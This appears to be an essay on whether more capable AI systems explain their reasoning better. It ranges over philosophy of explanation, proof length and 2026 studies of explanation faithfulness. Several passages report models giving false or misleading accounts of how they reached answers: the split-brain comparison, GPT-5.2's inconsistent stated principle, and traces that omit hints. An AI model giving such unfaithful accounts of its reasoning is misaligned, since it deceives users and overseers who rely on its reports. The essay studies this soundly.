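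Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, having learned from examples without any written explanation.

The experiment had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The grandmasters may also have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would play, since its moves were the standard for a correct answer. But they improved on positions they hadn't seen, so they hadn't just memorised the solutions. They were also among the best players in the world, with little left to learn from ordinary practice.

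Researchers could test explanations of new proofs in a similar way. They might give one group of number theorists a guide to the Riemann proof and another group only the theorem and the published outline, then ask both to prove a related result neither had seen. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions, and parts of that extension could provide suitable problems. To save the experts' time, a weaker model could try each guide first, as the weaker AlphaZero did. A guide that helps the model might still be useless to people, so the final test would need human readers.

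## Whether greater intelligence brings better explanations

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without an explanation of its ideas. A more capable system might provide one, or it might produce proofs that are even harder to follow. Which is more likely depends on whether explaining is part of intelligence, a separate ability, or something that becomes impossible once a system is far enough ahead of its readers.

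### Explaining as part of intelligence

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik started from the fact that thought can predict events. For example, an engineer can tell that a bridge will carry a train before anyone builds it. Craik divided such reasoning into three steps. The engineer translates the bridge into numbers or words, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge.

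Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a mechanical model of the tide. It used pulleys and levers to combine several oscillations into one that matched the tide's height. It worked the same way as the sea in the respects that mattered, though it looked nothing like it. Craik proposed that the brain also carries a "small-scale model" of the world, on which it can try out actions before taking them.

If so, a more intelligent system has better models, and a good model contains much of what an explanation needs. But the tide predictor couldn't explain why most coasts have two high tides a day, though an engineer who knew which pulleys stood for the Moon could. Craik's argument suggests that a good predictor contains something a person could explain, but not that the predictor can explain it. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that a system must understand what it is doing before it can explain it, which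 doesn't imply that any system that understands can explain.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a claim about the audience. The argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. People can do the same with the help of pencils, paper and computers.
3. Understanding an explanation is a kind of computation.
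4. So people can in principle understand whatever another mind can, however fast that mind works or however much it remembers.

Deutsch calls any being that can create explanations a "universal explainer", and would include an AI system with this ability.

Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, doubt that computing is enough for understanding. Someone with an endless notebook could calculate an enormous number by following rules without understanding it, and a small child could learn to manipulate logical symbols without knowing what they were for. They also point out that human memory is finite, so some ideas may be too big for anyone to hold in mind. These are good reasons to doubt that people will in practice understand everything a machine does, although nobody has identified an idea that people could never learn.

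Even if Deutsch is right, people can understand an explanation only once somebody has one, and a system might solve problems without having an explanation to give.

### Solving without knowing how

In 1966 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that people can know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't say how. Polanyi noted that police could get a description from a witness by having them choose from pictures of noses and mouths, so the right tool can help people express some of this knowledge.

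Riding a bicycle is another of Polanyi's examples. At a given angle of lean, a cyclist who doubles their speed has to make a turn four times as wide. Most cyclists follow this rule without ever having heard it, and knowing it isn't enough to keep someone from falling off.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns Polanyi's observation into a general limit. Cheng argues that if people could describe everything a language model does in readable rules, the rules would amount to an expert system, a kind of program built in the 1980s from specialists' knowledge written as if-then rules. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist. That doesn't follow from the weakness of the expert systems people managed to write, because a rulebook that matched a language model would be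 vastly longer than any of them.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know why they do things, but give reasons anyway. In one experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

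Other psychologists, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, objected in 1980 that such experiments ask people for their reasons afterwards. They argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while they are working on a problem.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a problem-solving experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One who didn't mention it, a psychology professor, credited a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees.

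These people could show that their solution worked and explain why, but they could not accurately describe how they had found it.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) compares models' reasoning traces with the reports of split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If researchers show the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, the patient may get up. The left hemisphere, which controls speech and never saw the word, then gives a fluent but false reason for getting up. Šekrst suggests that stronger models may be more prone to giving false accounts of how they reached an answer, because they can solve more problems internally before they write anything.

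### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI systems can have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. The argument has three premises:

1. A completely accurate explanation includes everything that contributed to the decision.
2. A large network's decision depends on billions of numbers.
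3. People can't understand a list of billions of numbers, and any shorter version leaves something out.

Yampolskiy's example is a lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would help nobody, and naming only the two most important would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

The first premise is too strong. Suppose each fact adds or subtracts points and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below zero. If two facts subtract 30 points and the other 98 can add at most 25 in total, those two facts guarantee a refusal. "These two facts were enough" is then a short and accurate explanation, though incomplete. But if a hundred small additions and subtractions leave the applicant one point below zero, there may be no short explanation, and Yampolskiy's argument applies. Real networks do more than add up points, which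 makes it harder to find a few facts that guarantee the result.

Yampolskiy also appeals to data compression. There are more strings of a given length than shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits. This limits how briefly anyone can describe an arbitrary network, but a justification doesn't have to describe the network that produced it. For example, the factors of 8,633 are equally short whether a pocket calculator or a model with a trillion parameters finds them.

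A third argument, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, doesn't show that an AI system's proof could be unexplainable. According to the theorem, some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, so it doesn't apply to a statement the system has proved.

Yampolskiy argues more convincingly that an explanation can exist and still be useless to people. Anyone could in principle turn a neural network into a gigantic tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. This also counts against Cheng, since such a tree would be a set of readable rules as capable as the network. Three obstacles can keep people from understanding an explanation: length, missing concepts, and the absence of any shorter version.

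### Too long to read

Yampolskiy suggests that a chess program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. Checking that explanation means following a single line of play if the opponent has only one legal reply each time, but about 18 quadrillion lines if the opponent has 30.

A famous example in mathematics concerns Pythagorean triples, sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The question was whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

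The first half has a short proof, a colouring of 7,824 numbers that anyone with a computer can test. The second half is the claim that none of the 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings of 7,825 numbers works. The researchers split the problem into about a million cases, and a supercomputer eliminated them all in about two days. The resulting proof is almost 200 terabytes long and would take about 250,000 years to read at normal speed.

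People can still understand part of the reason. The number 7,825 is the largest number in several triples, including 625, 7,800, 7,825 and 5,180, 5,865, 7,825. If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, 7,825 can't be either colour. The proof shows that every valid colouring of the smaller numbers creates such a conflict. It doesn't explain in general why the conflict becomes unavoidable at 7,825 rather than at another number. Every step is easy, and a more intelligent reader would gain little from reading them all.

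### Too advanced for the reader

A short explanation may depend on concepts that the reader doesn't have. Yampolskiy compares people listening to a superintelligent system to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. The child may hear about a seed and an egg, which is true but incomplete, or about a stork, which is false.

Yampolskiy predicts that people couldn't understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another, and there is no established way to assign an IQ to a concept. Teaching also changes what people can understand. A five-year-old can later learn about DNA at school, and students now learn calculus, which no mathematician in 1600 knew. A person may be unable to follow an explanation now and may need years of study to do so, but that isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

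### No shorter version

Some theorems have no short proof within a particular system of axioms. Gödel announced a result about this in 1936, and a later variation on his ideas shows how it can happen. In a formal system that proves only true statements, let G be the statement "G has no proof in this system with fewer than a billion symbols". If G were false, it would have such a proof, and the system would have proved a false statement. So G is true and has no proof that short. It can still be proved, at great length, by checking every string of fewer than a billion symbols and confirming that none of them proves G.

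Yet the argument just given establishes G in a few sentences. It is shorter because it assumes that the system proves only true statements, which the system can't prove about itself. Gödel showed more generally that moving to a stronger system can shorten infinitely many proofs by an enormous factor. A statement whose shortest proof in one system is very long may therefore have a short proof in another.

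### What new concepts and summaries leave to trust

A new concept can have the same effect without any new axioms. For example, if two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can't cover the rest. A computer could show this by trying every arrangement, but it also follows from the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so two squares will always be left over.

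This argument is just as short for a board with a million squares. But in *resolution*, a simple form of logic closely related to the methods used on the triples problem, proofs of the same fact grow exponentially with the width of the board. We therefore can't tell from a huge computer proof whether the result also has a short explanation, like the one based on the colours of the squares.

If nobody has found such an idea, an author can still write summaries in layers. Readers start with the main claims, then read the details of any that seem doubtful. The outline of the Riemann proof is organized this way, though most readers still rely on the Lean code for the hard estimate.

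How much the reader has to trust depends on what the summary covers. A reader can check the whole chessboard colouring argument, but for the triples, the reader can understand the method and must rely on programs to confirm that it covered every case. Other people can check this with independent programs.

A summary of how a model reached its answer requires more trust, because no proof assistant can reject a summary that omits the decisive factor. Cheng cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", which says that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about the model's behaviour on some inputs. Such an explanation might still be right about the case at hand, but the reader needs tests to find out. Sarkar argues that explanations may never catch up with the growing complexity of models, and that this matters less than it seems because even incorrect models and explanations can be useful.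 That is a fair point about everyday tools, but it offers little help to someone investigating why a model did something dangerous.

### Stating a concept and using it

When a person explains an idea well, it usually suggests that they can use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether this is also true of models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to recognise, produce and edit examples of them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

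The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples. They gave the wrong answer about 27 per cent of the time when recognising examples, which is reported as a 55 per cent failure rate on a scale where random guessing counts as 100 per cent.

People who can define a concept correctly can't always use it, although the researchers assumed they could. The physicist Eric Mazur found that Harvard students who could recite Newton's third law still thought that a heavy truck hits a light car with more force than the car hits the truck.

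These models are now old, but newer tests have found related gaps. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used puzzles in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the usual way. The researchers also asked them to write the rule as a program, recognise valid pairs, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. The models passed all five tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles.

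Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85 per cent of the time passes all five only 44 per cent of the time. Inconsistency between attempts at the same task also explains much of it. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, it failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given the five different tasks again, compared with 20.2 per cent when given a single task five times.

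Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with its program only 21.1 per cent of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer must contradict a fully correct program, so the figure doesn't show how often models contradict their own rules.

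On their 50 new puzzles, the models wrote a correct program for only 6 to 25 per cent, but could work backwards from a result for 29 to 71 per cent. In the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, definitions had been the easy part, probably because textbooks contain them. When a model had to discover a rule for itself, stating it in full was harder than using it once, as Polanyi might have expected. The comparison is a little unfair, because each program had to work on many examples and each backwards answer on only one.

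Models sometimes fail to apply information that they can correctly identify when asked directly. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested small models on short stories about people who don't know something important, such as a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing they are mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what the person knew 99.4 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted what the person would do next only 28.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing between the two options. Adding a reminder to the prompt to consider what the person knew raised the accuracy of these predictions to 63.2 per cent.

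### Do more capable models explain better?

Four studies from 2026 compare the explanations of stronger and weaker models, but they measure different things.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify a text, such as a film review, and then edit it just enough to change their own verdict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether 18 models' explanations helped other models predict their answers to similar questions. They measured the share of possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

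(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions go from 80 to 86 per cent correct, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito gave weaker models partial reasoning traces from 12 stronger models and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports how people rated the reasons that models acting as judges gave for their verdicts.

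| Study | What counts as a better explanation | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model's edit changes its own verdict | Better by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size |
| Mayne and colleagues | Others can predict the model's answers more accurately | Better with size among small open models, no clear trend among commercial ones |
| Roytburg and colleagues | A weaker model can use the trace to reach the right answer | Slightly worse (correlation with accuracy −0.39) |
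| *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* | A person rates the reasons as high quality | Up to 98% for two stronger models, 80 to 86% for a small one |

The ratings of judges' reasons concern justifications, which unsurprisingly improve when a model understands the task better and so has better reasons to offer. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that high ratings don't guarantee that people learn from an explanation.

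The gain found by Kalyvas and colleagues may show only that a model became better at the task, not that its accounts of its own process became more faithful. Anyone who understands film reviews can make a negative one sound positive without knowing how a particular model classifies them. Asking the models to identify the key evidence first made their edits look more like human reasoning but less reliable at changing the models' verdicts.

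Mayne and colleagues have better evidence about process. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with scores of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model. That information may come from the training that shaped both its answers and its reasons, rather than from the model observing its own computation.

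But this advantage didn't clearly grow with capability among commercial models. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every model that used them. For example, GPT-5.2 said it would let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The hint tests also showed almost no link between a model's size and how often it acknowledged a hint in its trace.

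A capable author can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues found that their most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in helping weaker models. The trend is weak, though, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful.

None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, and none tested explanations of new discoveries.

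### If it understood, could it explain?

Understanding a solution doesn't guarantee the ability to explain how it was found. Maier's participants understood how to tie the cords together but mostly couldn't say what had given them the idea. Understanding also doesn't guarantee a short explanation that suits every reader.

The claim that greater intelligence brings better explanations holds in a narrower form for results that rest on explicit reasons, such as theorems. A system that understands why a theorem is true should be able to give reasons that a reader with the right background can check piece by piece, and to say what happens when the conditions change. The reasons may be long, and the reader may have to learn new concepts first.

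The chessboard shows how to test this. A model could recite the argument about colours from memory, so it is better to ask what happens if someone removes one black square and one white square instead. The argument then no longer rules out a covering, and the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that one always exists. A model that had only memorised the original answer might say that the dominoes still don't fit. With a new theorem, a mathematician could ask the model which step fails without a particular assumption, and then check the answer.

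Failing such a test reveals less about skills like recognising a face or sensing which approach to a problem is promising, because a system may be very good at these and still have no reasons to give.

More capable systems should get better at passing the test, because finding reasons and working out their consequences are themselves problems to solve. Whether they write those reasons down for people depends on what developers train and ask them to do. People used Claude for both the original Riemann proof and the readable edition.
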